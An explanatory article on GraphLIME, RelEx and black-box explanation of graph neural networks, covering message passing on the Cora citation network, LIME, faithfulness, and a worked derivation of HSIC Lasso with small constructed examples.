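# GraphLIME, RelEx and the explanation of graph neural networks from inputs and outputs alone

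## What does it mean to explain a graph neural network from the outside?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network for graphs, which are sets of items (nodes) and the links between them (edges). It computes an output for each node from that node's own data and the data of the nodes linked to it. People use GNNs to detect fraud, design drugs and recommend products, and Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, point out that predictions in such fields have to be highly trustworthy. But a GNN outputs its predictions without explaining them. A post-hoc explainer is a method that tries to work out what a particular prediction by an already trained model was based on.

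*GraphLIME* (Huang, Yamada and colleagues, 2020) looks for the node features (the numbers describing each node) behind a prediction, and *RelEx* (Zhang, Defazio and Ramesh, 2020) looks for the edges. Both methods need only black-box access, meaning they use the model's inputs and outputs but not its weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its gradients (how fast its output changes as an input changes).

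### Papers, words and citations

Cora, for example, is a network of 2,708 machine learning papers and the 5,429 citations between them. Each paper is a node and each citation an edge. A paper's features are 1,433 zeros and ones, one per word in a fixed dictionary, with a 1 wherever the paper contains the word. The dataset collection NetSet lists 49,216 word uses, or about 18 per paper, so nearly all of the features are zero. Every paper belongs to one of seven topics, which *A Comprehensive Analytical Survey on Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Graph Representation Learning Methods* (2021) lists as Case Based, Genetic Algorithms, Neural Networks, Probabilistic Methods, Reinforcement Learning, Rule Learning and Theory. Node classification here means predicting the topic of a paper whose label the model has not seen.

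Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained a GNN on the words and citation links of all the papers, with only 20 papers per topic labelled. It classified 81.5% of the test papers correctly. When they removed the links, so that the network had to classify each paper from its own words, accuracy fell to 55.1%. An explanation of this model that left out the links would miss much of what its accuracy depends on.

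Links help because papers mostly cite papers on their own topic. This tendency of linked nodes to have similar features and labels is called homophily. *Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) measures it as the share of a node's neighbours that have the node's own label, averaged over all nodes with at least one neighbour, and reports 0.83 for Cora. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) uses edge homophily, the share of edges that join two nodes with the same label, and reports 0.81 for Cora but only 0.23 for Chameleon, a network of Wikipedia articles. Homophily also makes a classifier harder to explain, because if a paper and its neighbours use the same words, it is difficult to tell from outside whose words the model used.

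### One round of message passing

GNNs combine information from a node and its neighbours by message passing. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) splits each round into three computations. The model computes a message for each pair of linked nodes, aggregates the messages arriving at each node, and updates the node's numbers using the aggregate and its previous numbers.

A toy version has four papers, two words ("reward" and "neuron") and two topics. Paper A contains only "neuron" and is linked to B and C, which contain only "reward". B and C are each linked to paper D, which contains only "neuron". In every round, each paper's number for each word becomes the average of its own and its neighbours'. After the last round, a paper's topic is Reinforcement Learning if its number for "reward" is larger, and Neural Networks if its number for "neuron" is larger.

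| Paper | Neighbours | Start (reward, neuron) | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | (0, 1) | (2/3, 1/3) | (4/9, 5/9) |
| B | A, D | (1, 0) | (1/3, 2/3) | (5/9, 4/9) |
| C | A, D | (1, 0) | (1/3, 2/3) | (5/9, 4/9) |
| D | B, C | (0, 1) | (2/3, 1/3) | (4/9, 5/9) |

Judged by its own words, A is a Neural Networks paper. After one round, it becomes a Reinforcement Learning paper because of a word it doesn't contain. After two rounds, it becomes a Neural Networks paper again because of D, which has no link to A. Without D in the graph, the two-round result for A is 5/9 to 4/9 in favour of Reinforcement Learning.

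A real GNN adds trained weights and a nonlinear step. Kipf and Welling's two-round network is

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\ \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat{A} X W^{(0)}\right) W^{(1)}\right)$$

where $X$ holds the features of all the papers, $\hat{A}$ does the (weighted) averaging over neighbours, $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$ are the weights, ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and softmax turns the final scores into probabilities for the seven topics. The matrix $\hat{A}$ appears twice, once per round.

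With two rounds of message passing, the model's prediction for a node can depend only on the part of the graph within two steps of that node. This part is the node's computation graph, and as Ying and colleagues observe, it fully determines the information the model has for that prediction. An explainer can therefore ignore the rest of Cora. However, the survey *Graph Learning* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty of explaining GNNs to this dependence on nodes several steps away.

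### Four levels of access

What an explainer can find out depends on what its user can get hold of.

Explaining a model from the outside requires, at minimum, a list of predictions the model has already made. GraphLIME needs nothing else from the model. It takes the nodes within a few links of the node being explained, looks up the model's output for each, and uses a feature selection method called HSIC Lasso to pick out features that vary with those outputs. Someone with a copy of the Cora dataset and a file of the model's predicted probabilities could use GraphLIME without running the model.

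A user who can also submit altered graphs can do experiments. RelEx depends on this. It queries the model on many cut-down versions of a node's computation graph, trains a surrogate (a second model fitted to the first one's answers), and then searches the surrogate for the edges that matter. Deliberate changes of this sort are called perturbations, and they buy something that a list of old predictions can't supply. Suppose "reward" and "policy" always turn up in the same papers. Then no list of predictions, however long, will show which of the two words the model relies on, whereas deleting one of them and running the model again might settle it. (RelEx itself perturbs edges and leaves the words alone.)

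Gradients come next. GNNExplainer, the method of Ying and colleagues and the one that both later papers measure themselves against, uses them to learn a mask, a set of weights between 0 and 1 that say how much of each edge to keep. With $A_c$ for the edges of the computation graph, $X_c$ for its features and $\hat{y}$ for the predicted class, it looks for the mask $M$ that minimises

$$-\log P\left(\hat{y} \mid A_c \odot \sigma(M),\ X_c\right)$$

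Here $\odot$ multiplies each edge by its own mask value, and $\sigma$ maps those values into the range from 0 to 1. The optimization fades out edges while keeping the model confident in its original answer. A penalty on the size of the mask stops it from keeping every edge, and a second mask does the same for features. Both masks are learned by gradient descent through the trained model, so the model must be differentiable and the user must be able to compute its gradients.

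Ying and colleagues call their method, GNNExplainer, model-agnostic, which is true in the sense that it handles any GNN built on message passing. Zhang and colleagues want the term to cover more models. They point to relational models built from logical rules, which have no usable gradients, and to popular GNN implementations that take a list of edges as input, whereas GNNExplainer expects a full adjacency matrix.

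Full access means being able to read the network's weights. Decomposition methods such as GNN-LRP distribute the prediction score backwards, layer by layer, to the input. Kakkad and colleagues note that this requires the weights of every layer.

The same survey classes both GraphLIME and RelEx as black-box surrogate methods. This is reasonable, but it hides the difference between using existing predictions and querying the model for new ones, which is arguably the largest difference on the scale. More access to the model doesn't guarantee a better explanation. Kakkad and colleagues warn that a gradient measures sensitivity, not importance. Where the output has levelled off, the gradient can be close to zero for an input that the prediction depends on.

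### LIME, and why it doesn't transfer

Both methods descend from LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed for ordinary classifiers of texts, images and tables. To explain why a classifier gave a text a certain label, LIME makes thousands of copies of the text with random words missing and runs the classifier on each one. It then fits a simple linear model to the answers, counting copies close to the original more heavily:

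$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\left(f(z) - g(z')\right)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\right)$$

The original text is $x$, each altered copy is $z$, and $z'$ records which words that copy still has. The classifier is $f$, the simple model is $g$, $D$ is a distance between texts, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly a copy's weight falls with its distance from $x$. A cap on the number of words in $g$ keeps it short enough to read. The explanation is the list of those words with their weights in $g$.

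LIME can reveal that a classifier has learned a quirk of its dataset. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on data it hadn't trained on. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

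The recipe has well-known weaknesses even on the kinds of data it was designed for. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) collects cases where the altered copies don't capture the classifier's relevant behaviour near the original, where the simple model is too simple to approximate the classifier, and where two runs on the same input give different explanations.

LIME has further problems on a graph, and the toy example shows the most basic one. LIME would explain paper A only by deleting words from A. A has just one word, which isn't "reward", so "reward" could never appear in the explanation, even though it supplied 4/9 of A's final score and would have decided the outcome without D. Huang and colleagues criticize LIME more generally for ignoring graph structure.

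This assumes that each data point is independent. Getoor warned that statistical methods that make this assumption can lead to wrong conclusions on linked records, and Zhang and colleagues criticise nearly all the explainers before theirs for the same reason. In Cora, changing a word in one paper can also change the predictions for its neighbours, so an explainer should perturb a whole neighbourhood.

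The linear model is also a limitation, because it adds up separate contributions. Ying and colleagues give the example of an edge that matters only if another path exists to close a cycle, which no sum of separate edge weights can express. Trying every combination of edges is impractical, because the number of combinations doubles with each edge and exceeds a billion at thirty edges.

GraphLIME and RelEx each keep a different part of LIME. GraphLIME keeps the simple model that a person can read, but allows it to be nonlinear and uses a node's real neighbours instead of perturbed copies of the node. RelEx keeps the perturbations and the queries but fits a surrogate that is itself a GNN. A person can't read an explanation directly from a GNN, so RelEx also has to search for a mask.

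### Faithful or merely plausible

Neither half is useful unless the result matches what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that writers on explanation often confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. LIME's finding that the classifier treated "Posting" as a sign of atheism was useful because it was implausible, since no sensible person would pick that word.

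An explanation is dangerous when it is convincing but unfaithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model reached it. They think this may be the worst case, because the judge will act on it.

In the toy network, "A contains 'neuron'" is a natural but incomplete explanation for A's label after two rounds. Deleting that word flips the prediction, but so does deleting D while leaving the word in place. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) describes a check for faithfulness as testing whether an explanation contains "all and only the elements responsible for the prediction". This explanation fails that check because it omits D.

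Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. They argue that people can't tell whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. They also rule out answer keys written by people, which much of the research on GNNs relies on. Ying and colleagues, for instance, attached 80 small house-shaped patterns to a random graph, labelled nodes by their position in a house, and scored explainers on whether they highlighted the houses. *Explaining Hypergraph Neural Networks* (2024) objects that the network may have learned to rely on some variant or correlate of the planted pattern, in which case a faithful explainer would score lower. Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, likewise hold that explanations should be judged against the model's behaviour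 and not human labels. Some papers now choose their terms accordingly. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026), for example, reports agreement with a planted pattern as a measure of plausibility.

The objection seems right, but researchers have a reason to keep planting patterns. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) notes that real graphs rarely have a known correct explanation to compare with. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against demanding perfection. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will be wrong somewhere, and they would rather ask how faithful a method is, and on which inputs, than whether it is faithful.

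### Which features, and which edges?

This question has to be asked separately for GraphLIME and RelEx, because GraphLIME identifies the features that mattered to a prediction and RelEx identifies the edges. GraphLIME explains a Cora prediction with a short list of words. For paper A in the toy network, the list might well include "neuron", but it can't show that D's copy of the word was decisive. RelEx's explanation is a small piece of the citation network, which could include the route from D through B to A but can't show which word made that route matter. Two such explanations of the same prediction could both be faithful and have nothing in common.

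## How does GraphLIME choose the features it reports?

GraphLIME treats the nodes around the one it is explaining as a small dataset, and works in four steps:

1. Collect the target node and every node within N links of it.
2. Record each node's features and the model's output for it.
3. Fit HSIC Lasso, which gives every feature a coefficient of zero or more.
4. Report the K features with the largest coefficients.

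None of these steps changes an input, so GraphLIME avoids LIME's many extra runs of the model. Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of Google's Inception image classifier with LIME. GraphLIME also doesn't rely on the model's outputs for unnatural inputs, such as a paper with half its words missing, because every node in its dataset is real. However, it can only learn from the variation already present in the neighbourhood.

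The third step is the main one, and it uses HSIC Lasso, a method older than GraphLIME. *High-Dimensional Feature Selection by Feature-Wise Kernelized Lasso* (Yamada, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2012) introduced HSIC Lasso for problems such as picking out the relevant genes from thousands of candidates. Makoto Yamada later co-wrote the GraphLIME paper, which applies the same method to a much smaller and more local dataset.

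### The neighbourhood as a dataset

Huang and colleagues used N = 2 in their experiments. The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) suggests setting N to the number of layers (rounds of message passing) in the GNN. For a two-layer network, N = 2 selects exactly the nodes in the target's computation graph.

On Cora, each node contributes its 1,433 word features, each zero or one, and the model's seven topic probabilities for it. Twenty papers with 18 words each can contain at most 360 different words, so in a neighbourhood of that size at least 1,073 features are zero for every paper. GraphLIME can't report these features, because their values don't vary with the output.

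Each row pairs a node's own words with an output that the model computed partly from other nodes' words. GraphLIME doesn't record which node each word came from.

GraphLIME gives every node in the neighbourhood equal weight, including the target, whereas LIME weights its data points by their closeness to the target. Two nodes with the same neighbourhood therefore get the same explanation. In the toy network of papers A to D, every paper is within two links of every other, so with N = 2 all four papers get the same list of words, even though the two-round model puts two of them in Neural Networks and two in Reinforcement Learning.

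### Measuring dependence by comparing pairs

GraphLIME has to measure how strongly a feature and the output depend on each other. Correlation, the usual measure, only detects straight-line relationships. Suppose a feature has the values 0, 1 and 2 on a hundred nodes each, and the model outputs 1 for the nodes with the middle value and 0 for the others. The feature completely determines the output, yet their correlation is zero.

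*Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms* (Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues, 2005) introduced the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure that can detect relationships like this one. It compares nodes in pairs. If the output depends on a feature, two nodes with similar values of that feature should tend to have similar outputs.

"Similar" needs a definition, and GraphLIME uses the Gaussian kernel:

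$$k(x_i, x_j) = \exp\left(-\frac{(x_i - x_j)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This equals 1 when nodes $i$ and $j$ have the same value, and falls towards 0 as their values move apart. The width $\sigma$ sets how fast it falls. For the model's outputs, which are lists of probabilities, the squared difference becomes the squared distance between the two lists.

The similarities between every pair of nodes make up a table called a Gram matrix. Take four nodes for which the model's outputs are $y = (1, 1, 0, 0)$. With $\sigma = 1$, two nodes with different outputs have a similarity of $e^{-1/2} \approx 0.61$, and the Gram matrix of the outputs is

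$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0.61 & 0.61 \\ 1 & 1 & 0.61 & 0.61 \\ 0.61 & 0.61 & 1 & 1 \\ 0.61 & 0.61 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

GraphLIME builds a Gram matrix $K$ for each feature in the same way, to measure how well that matrix matches the output's Gram matrix.

Comparing the raw tables doesn't work, because all their entries are positive, so any two tables look alike. For example, the feature $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ is unrelated to $y$, since one node of each output value has the feature and one lacks it. But if you multiply the two tables entry by entry, add up the products and divide by the sizes of the tables, you get 0.94 out of a possible 1.

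Centring solves this by subtracting from each entry the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then adding back the mean of the whole table. In matrix form, the centred table is $HLH$, where $H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, $I$ is the identity matrix, $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones and $n$ is the number of nodes. Every row and column now sums to zero, and an entry is positive only if that pair of nodes is more alike than the averages would predict. In $L$, each 1 becomes 0.20 and each 0.61 becomes −0.20. After centring, the match between $y$ and the unrelated feature is exactly zero.

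The last step is to normalise, which means dividing each centred table by its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries):

$$\bar{L} = \frac{HLH}{\lVert HLH \rVert_F}, \qquad \bar{K} = \frac{HKH}{\lVert HKH \rVert_F}$$

The entries of $\bar{L}$ in the example are all 1/4 or −1/4. The normalised HSIC of a feature $f$ and the output $y$ is

$$\mathrm{NHSIC}(f, y) = \mathrm{tr}(\bar{K}\bar{L}) = \sum_{i,j} \bar{K}_{ij}\bar{L}_{ij}$$

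where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix. The value lies between 0 and 1. For the 300 nodes with the values 0, 1 and 2, it comes to about 0.26 with $\sigma = 1$, where the correlation was zero.

HSIC Lasso originally used HSIC without the normalising step. Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2016) added it in *Ultra High-Dimensional Nonlinear Feature Selection for Big Biological Data* because one feature can have a higher raw HSIC than another without being more closely associated with the output. GraphLIME uses the normalised version. The same quantity is also used to compare the internal representations of neural networks, under the name centred kernel alignment. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes it as the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables.

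With a Gaussian kernel and unlimited data, HSIC is zero if and only if the two quantities are statistically independent, which is the main reason for preferring it to correlation. But a neighbourhood contains a limited number of samples. Yamada and colleagues (2012) note that the error of the estimate shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that the usual estimator, the one above, gives inflated scores on finite samples.

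### For zeros and ones, HSIC is a squared correlation

This calculation reduces to a familiar one when a feature is binary, as every feature in Cora is, and the outputs take only two values.

A Gaussian kernel on binary data has only two possible values. It is 1 if the two nodes agree and some constant $c$ if they differ, where $c = e^{-1/(2\sigma^2)}$. Now recode the feature $f$ as $s = 2f - \mathbf{1}$, so that its zeros become −1 and its ones stay 1. The product $s_i s_j$ is 1 when the nodes agree and −1 when they differ, which means that

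$$K = \frac{1+c}{2}\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top + \frac{1-c}{2}\,ss^\top$$

Centring removes the first term, because it is the same for every pair. It turns $s$ into $2\tilde{f}$, where $\tilde{f}$ is the feature with its mean subtracted:

$$HKH = 2(1-c)\,\tilde{f}\tilde{f}^\top$$

The Frobenius norm of $\tilde{f}\tilde{f}^\top$ is $\lVert\tilde{f}\rVert^2$, so after normalising, the factor $2(1-c)$ cancels and leaves

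$$\bar{K} = \frac{\tilde{f}\tilde{f}^\top}{\lVert\tilde{f}\rVert^2}$$

The same steps give $\bar{L} = \tilde{y}\tilde{y}^\top / \lVert\tilde{y}\rVert^2$ for the outputs. Multiplying the two and taking the trace,

$$\mathrm{NHSIC}(f, y) = \frac{(\tilde{f}^\top\tilde{y})^2}{\lVert\tilde{f}\rVert^2\,\lVert\tilde{y}\rVert^2} = r^2$$

where $r$ is the ordinary correlation between the feature and the output.

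The kernel width has disappeared, so its setting doesn't matter on this kind of data. HSIC's ability to detect nonlinear relationships doesn't matter either, because any relationship between two binary quantities is linear. The kernel matters more when the features or outputs are continuous. In Pubmed, the other citation network that Huang and colleagues used, each feature is a weighted word frequency, so the 0-1-2 example could occur there. The probabilities that a GNN outputs also usually take more than two values across a neighbourhood.

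Those probabilities are also a reason to use the Gaussian kernel for the outputs. Yamada and colleagues found in 2012 that this kernel tends to perform poorly when the outputs are class labels. They recommended a delta kernel, which gives a positive similarity to two items of the same class and zero to any other pair. But GraphLIME has probabilities as well as labels, and the Gaussian kernel distinguishes a 51% prediction of a topic from a 99% prediction of the same topic, which a delta kernel would treat as identical.

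The squared correlation also has no sign, so a word that appears only in papers with a high output gets the same score as a word that appears only in papers with a low output. In the toy network, the one-round and two-round models classify all four papers in opposite ways, but GraphLIME gives the same explanation for both. Under each model, the papers with "reward" share one output and the papers without it share another, so the squared correlation is 1. A LIME weight would include a plus or minus sign.

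### HSIC Lasso

Ranking the features by normalised HSIC alone and reporting the top K would tend to produce a list of features that carry nearly the same information. If "reinforcement" scores highly on some neighbourhood, "policy" and "reward" probably do too, because the same papers use them.

The Lasso, which Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, handles repetition among features in ordinary linear regression. It fits all the features together and adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values (an L1 penalty). This pushes the coefficients of unhelpful features to exactly zero, whereas a penalty on squared coefficients would only make them small. LIME uses the Lasso to choose its K words before it computes their weights. However, the Lasso captures only linear relationships.

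One earlier attempt to get around that applied a nonlinear transformation to whole data points, so it selected data points instead of features. Another, the feature vector machine, did select features, but it measured their dependence by mutual information. This could make the optimization non-convex, so a solver might stop at a solution that wasn't the best one.

HSIC Lasso runs the regression on Gram matrices:

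$$\min_{\beta}\ \frac{1}{2}\left\lVert \bar{L} - \sum_{k=1}^{d} \beta_k \bar{K}^{(k)} \right\rVert_F^2 + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{d} \beta_k \qquad \text{with } \beta_1, \ldots, \beta_d \geq 0$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $\bar{K}^{(k)}$ is the centred and normalised Gram matrix of feature $k$, $\beta_k$ is its coefficient, and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. The formula can be read as a plain Lasso in which each data point is a pair of nodes. It predicts how similar the model's outputs are for the two nodes from how similar the nodes are in each feature. Twenty papers give 400 data points, counting each pair in both orders and each paper with itself.

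Yamada and colleagues (2012) ruled out negative coefficients because they would be hard to interpret. A negative coefficient would mean that nodes become less alike in output as they become more alike in the feature.

The reason this objective avoids repetition becomes visible when one multiplies out the square. For a symmetric matrix $M$, $\lVert M \rVert_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}(MM)$, so the first term is

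$$\frac{1}{2}\mathrm{tr}(\bar{L}\bar{L}) - \sum_{k} \beta_k\, \mathrm{tr}(\bar{K}^{(k)}\bar{L}) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k,m} \beta_k \beta_m\, \mathrm{tr}(\bar{K}^{(k)}\bar{K}^{(m)})$$

Each trace is a normalised HSIC. The first is that of the output with itself, which is 1. The objective, apart from the penalty, is therefore

$$\frac{1}{2} - \underbrace{\sum_{k} \beta_k\, \mathrm{NHSIC}(f_k, y)}_{\text{relevance}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{2}\sum_{k,m} \beta_k \beta_m\, \mathrm{NHSIC}(f_k, f_m)}_{\text{redundancy}}$$

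Minimizing the total gives a feature a larger coefficient if it depends strongly on the output (relevance) and a smaller one if it depends strongly on other features with large coefficients (redundancy). The terms with $k = m$ each contribute $\frac{1}{2}\beta_k^2$, which keeps any single coefficient from growing without limit.

An earlier statistical method also traded relevance against redundancy, but it chose features greedily, one after another, and could get stuck with a set that wasn't the best overall. The HSIC Lasso objective is convex, so a solver can find the global optimum. Toyokuni and Yamada (2023), in *Structural Explanations for Graph Neural Networks using HSIC*, count this as an advantage over explainers such as GNNExplainer, whose search for a mask has no such guarantee, and argue that it makes the results more stable. The advantage is real but limited, because the guarantee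 covers only how well the solver minimises the objective. It doesn't ensure that the GNN uses the selected features.

The method's memory use depends mainly on the number of samples, because every feature needs a table with one entry for each pair of samples. Yamada and colleagues (2016) calculated that the tables for an enzyme dataset with 15,328 samples and about a million features would take more than a petabyte of memory, so they had to approximate them. GraphLIME doesn't have this problem when neighbourhoods are small. A neighbourhood of 20 papers with 1,433 words as features needs about 570,000 numbers, which any laptop can hold.

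### An example with four nodes

Take the four nodes with outputs $y = (1, 1, 0, 0)$ again, and give them three binary features:

| Node | Output $y$ | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $f_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The feature $f_1$ matches the output perfectly, $f_2$ is unrelated to it, and $f_3$ matches on three nodes out of four.

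Because everything is binary, the relevances are squared correlations. Subtracting the means gives

$$\tilde{y} = \tilde{f}_1 = \left(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac12\right), \quad \tilde{f}_2 = \left(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12, \tfrac12, -\tfrac12\right), \quad \tilde{f}_3 = \left(\tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac14, -\tfrac34\right)$$

The relevance of $f_1$ is 1 and that of $f_2$ is 0. For $f_3$, the product $\tilde{f}_3^\top\tilde{y}$ is 1/2, $\lVert\tilde{f}_3\rVert^2$ is 3/4 and $\lVert\tilde{y}\rVert^2$ is 1, so the relevance is $(1/2)^2 / (3/4) = 1/3$. The same calculation gives a redundancy of 0 between $f_1$ and $f_2$, and of 1/3 between $f_3$ and each of the others.

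$f_3$ has the second-highest relevance, but HSIC Lasso also accounts for redundancy between features. In 2016, Yamada and colleagues solved it with least angle regression, which adds features one at a time. At each stage, a feature's score is its relevance minus the sum of its redundancies with the features already chosen, each weighted by the chosen feature's coefficient. Before any feature is chosen, the scores of $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ are 1, 0 and 1/3, so $f_1$ is added first and its coefficient starts to grow.

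As $\beta_1$ grows, the score of $f_1$ falls to $1 - \beta_1$, because the part of the output it has already accounted for no longer counts. The score of $f_3$ falls to $\frac13 - \frac13\beta_1$, which is always a third of the score of $f_1$, so $f_1$ keeps the highest score. The process ends when the highest score falls to the penalty $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, that happens at $\beta_1 = 0.9$, when the score of $f_3$ is about 0.033. The final coefficients are 0.9, 0 and 0.

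So HSIC Lasso drops $f_3$ because it adds no information about the output beyond what $f_1$ provides. A smaller penalty wouldn't bring $f_3$ back, because its final score is $\lambda/3$ and would need to exceed $\lambda$. Without $f_1$ in the dataset, however, $f_3$ would get a coefficient of $\frac13 - 0.1 \approx 0.23$ and would be the whole explanation. A coefficient of zero can therefore mean either that the feature has little to do with the output or that another feature made it unnecessary. GraphLIME's list doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

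With so few nodes, a feature can also score high by chance. If a binary feature is shuffled at random among $n$ nodes, its squared correlation with the output averages $1/(n-1)$, which is 1/3 for four nodes. The relevance of $f_3$ equals this average, and even a perfect score like that of $f_1$ would occur in a third of all shuffles. With 20 nodes the average falls to about 0.05, but there may then be hundreds of words, any of which could score high by chance.

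When two features match each other perfectly, which ones GraphLIME reports can depend on the solver. In the toy network, "reward" and "neuron" are exact opposites, because every paper has one and lacks the other. Each has a relevance of 1, and their redundancy is also 1. The objective then depends only on the sum of their coefficients, which should be 0.9, and any way of dividing 0.9 between them is equally good. For paper A, GraphLIME could report "neuron", "reward" (which A doesn't contain), or both. Convexity guarantees the best value of the objective, but several sets of coefficients can share that value.

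### Where the links come in

So far, GraphLIME has used the citations only to decide which papers belong to the dataset, and it treats the collected papers as an unordered list. Huang and colleagues mention an option that uses the links again by weighting the kernels with the adjacency matrix (the table that records which nodes are linked). The comparison between nodes then takes account of whether they are connected, but the result is still a list of features, with no nodes or edges.

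Toyokuni and Yamada call this a major limitation, and they argue that for GNNs, knowing which nodes mattered is generally more important than knowing which features did. Their extension, StGraphLIME, keeps HSIC Lasso but changes its input. StGraphLIME makes many copies of a graph with random nodes missing, runs the model on each copy, and treats the presence or absence of each node as a binary feature. HSIC Lasso then selects the nodes whose presence varies with the model's output.

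One test used a GNN trained to tell rings of nodes from wheels, which are rings with an added hub node. Given a wheel and 200 copies of it with two nodes missing, StGraphLIME identified the hub more accurately than GNNExplainer did. This shows that HSIC Lasso does not depend on where its data comes from. GraphLIME's dataset excludes altered inputs by design, while StGraphLIME includes them in order to explain structure.

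### Choosing which explanations to show

A reader learns little about the model as a whole from the explanation of one prediction, and reading all 2,708 explanations would be impractical. GraphLIME therefore uses Submodular Pick, a procedure from Ribeiro and colleagues, to choose a small number of explanations that together cover the most important features.

It starts from a table $W$ with one row per explained node and one column per feature. The entry $W_{ij}$ is the coefficient of feature $j$ in the explanation of node $i$, or zero if that explanation doesn't include it. The importance of a feature across all the explanations is

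$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$$

The coverage of a set $V$ of explanations is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of them:

$$c(V) = \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}\left[\exists\, i \in V : W_{ij} > 0\right] I_j$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't, so a feature counts once no matter how many explanations include it. The user sets a budget $B$, the number of explanations they are willing to read, and the procedure looks for the $B$ explanations with the highest coverage.

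Suppose GraphLIME has explained three papers. The first explanation is "reward" (coefficient 0.9) and "policy" (0.4), the second is "reward" (0.8), and the third is "neuron" (0.5). The importances are $\sqrt{0.9 + 0.8} \approx 1.30$ for "reward", 0.63 for "policy" and 0.71 for "neuron". A user with time for two explanations should see the first, whose features have a total importance of 1.94, and then the third. The second has a larger coefficient than the third but would add no new feature.

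Finding the best set exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general. Submodular Pick therefore adds one explanation at a time, always the one that increases coverage the most. Coverage is submodular, meaning that the more explanations a set already contains, the less another one can add. This guarantees that the greedy method reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

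Some evidence suggests that the selection helps people. Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers which of two text classifiers would do better in the real world. The workers chose correctly more often after reading explanations selected by Submodular Pick than after reading randomly selected ones. Those were LIME explanations, though, and Submodular Pick does not check whether the explanations it receives are correct. If GraphLIME reports the wrong words for many nodes, those words gain importance, and Submodular Pick becomes more likely to show them.

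### From preprint to journal

GraphLIME appeared as a preprint in January 2020, and *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering* published the journal version in 2023. Researchers still use it as a standard example of a surrogate explainer. *Graph Reconstruction from Differentially Private GNN Explanations* (2026), for instance, includes it among the explainers in a privacy study, where an attacker tries to infer a hidden graph's links from explanations to which the owner has added random noise.

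GraphLIME's explanations leaked more than those of purely gradient-based methods. The paper attributes this to GraphLIME's pooling of the features of every node in the neighbourhood, which averages out noise. By its analysis, the signal-to-noise ratio improves with the square root of the number of nodes, so a neighbourhood of 100 nodes would improve it tenfold. Because of this pooling, the coefficients describe the neighbourhood as a whole, and the target node only as one member of it.

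## When do GraphLIME's assumptions break?

GraphLIME is an observational method. It records how features and outputs vary together across existing nodes, and never changes a feature to see how the output changes. Of the five surrogate explainers that Kakkad and colleagues tabulate, three run the GNN on altered inputs. A user has to make several assumptions to read GraphLIME's coefficients as an explanation of one node's prediction. These assumptions deserve testing, since *Private Graph Extraction via Feature Explanations* (2022) reports that GraphLIME's explanations had the lowest fidelity of those in its comparison.

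Each case below is a constructed example with a handful of papers and a model simple enough that we can see which words it relies on. The kernel width σ is 1 and the penalty λ is 0.1 unless stated otherwise.

### A stand-in for the words the model uses

GraphLIME assumes that a word that varies with the output also influences it. When two words occur in exactly the same papers, GraphLIME can't identify which one the model uses, and details of the solver determine which one appears on the list.

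That case at least ends in a tie. In the next one, the model outputs 1 if a paper contains "policy" or "agent", and ignores "reward":

| Paper | "policy" | "agent" | "reward" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The relevance is 1/2 for "policy", 1/5 for "agent" and 1 for "reward". GraphLIME gives "reward" a coefficient of 0.9 and the other two words zero, even though the model uses those two and ignores "reward". Deleting "reward" from paper 1 would not change the output, but deleting "policy" would flip it.

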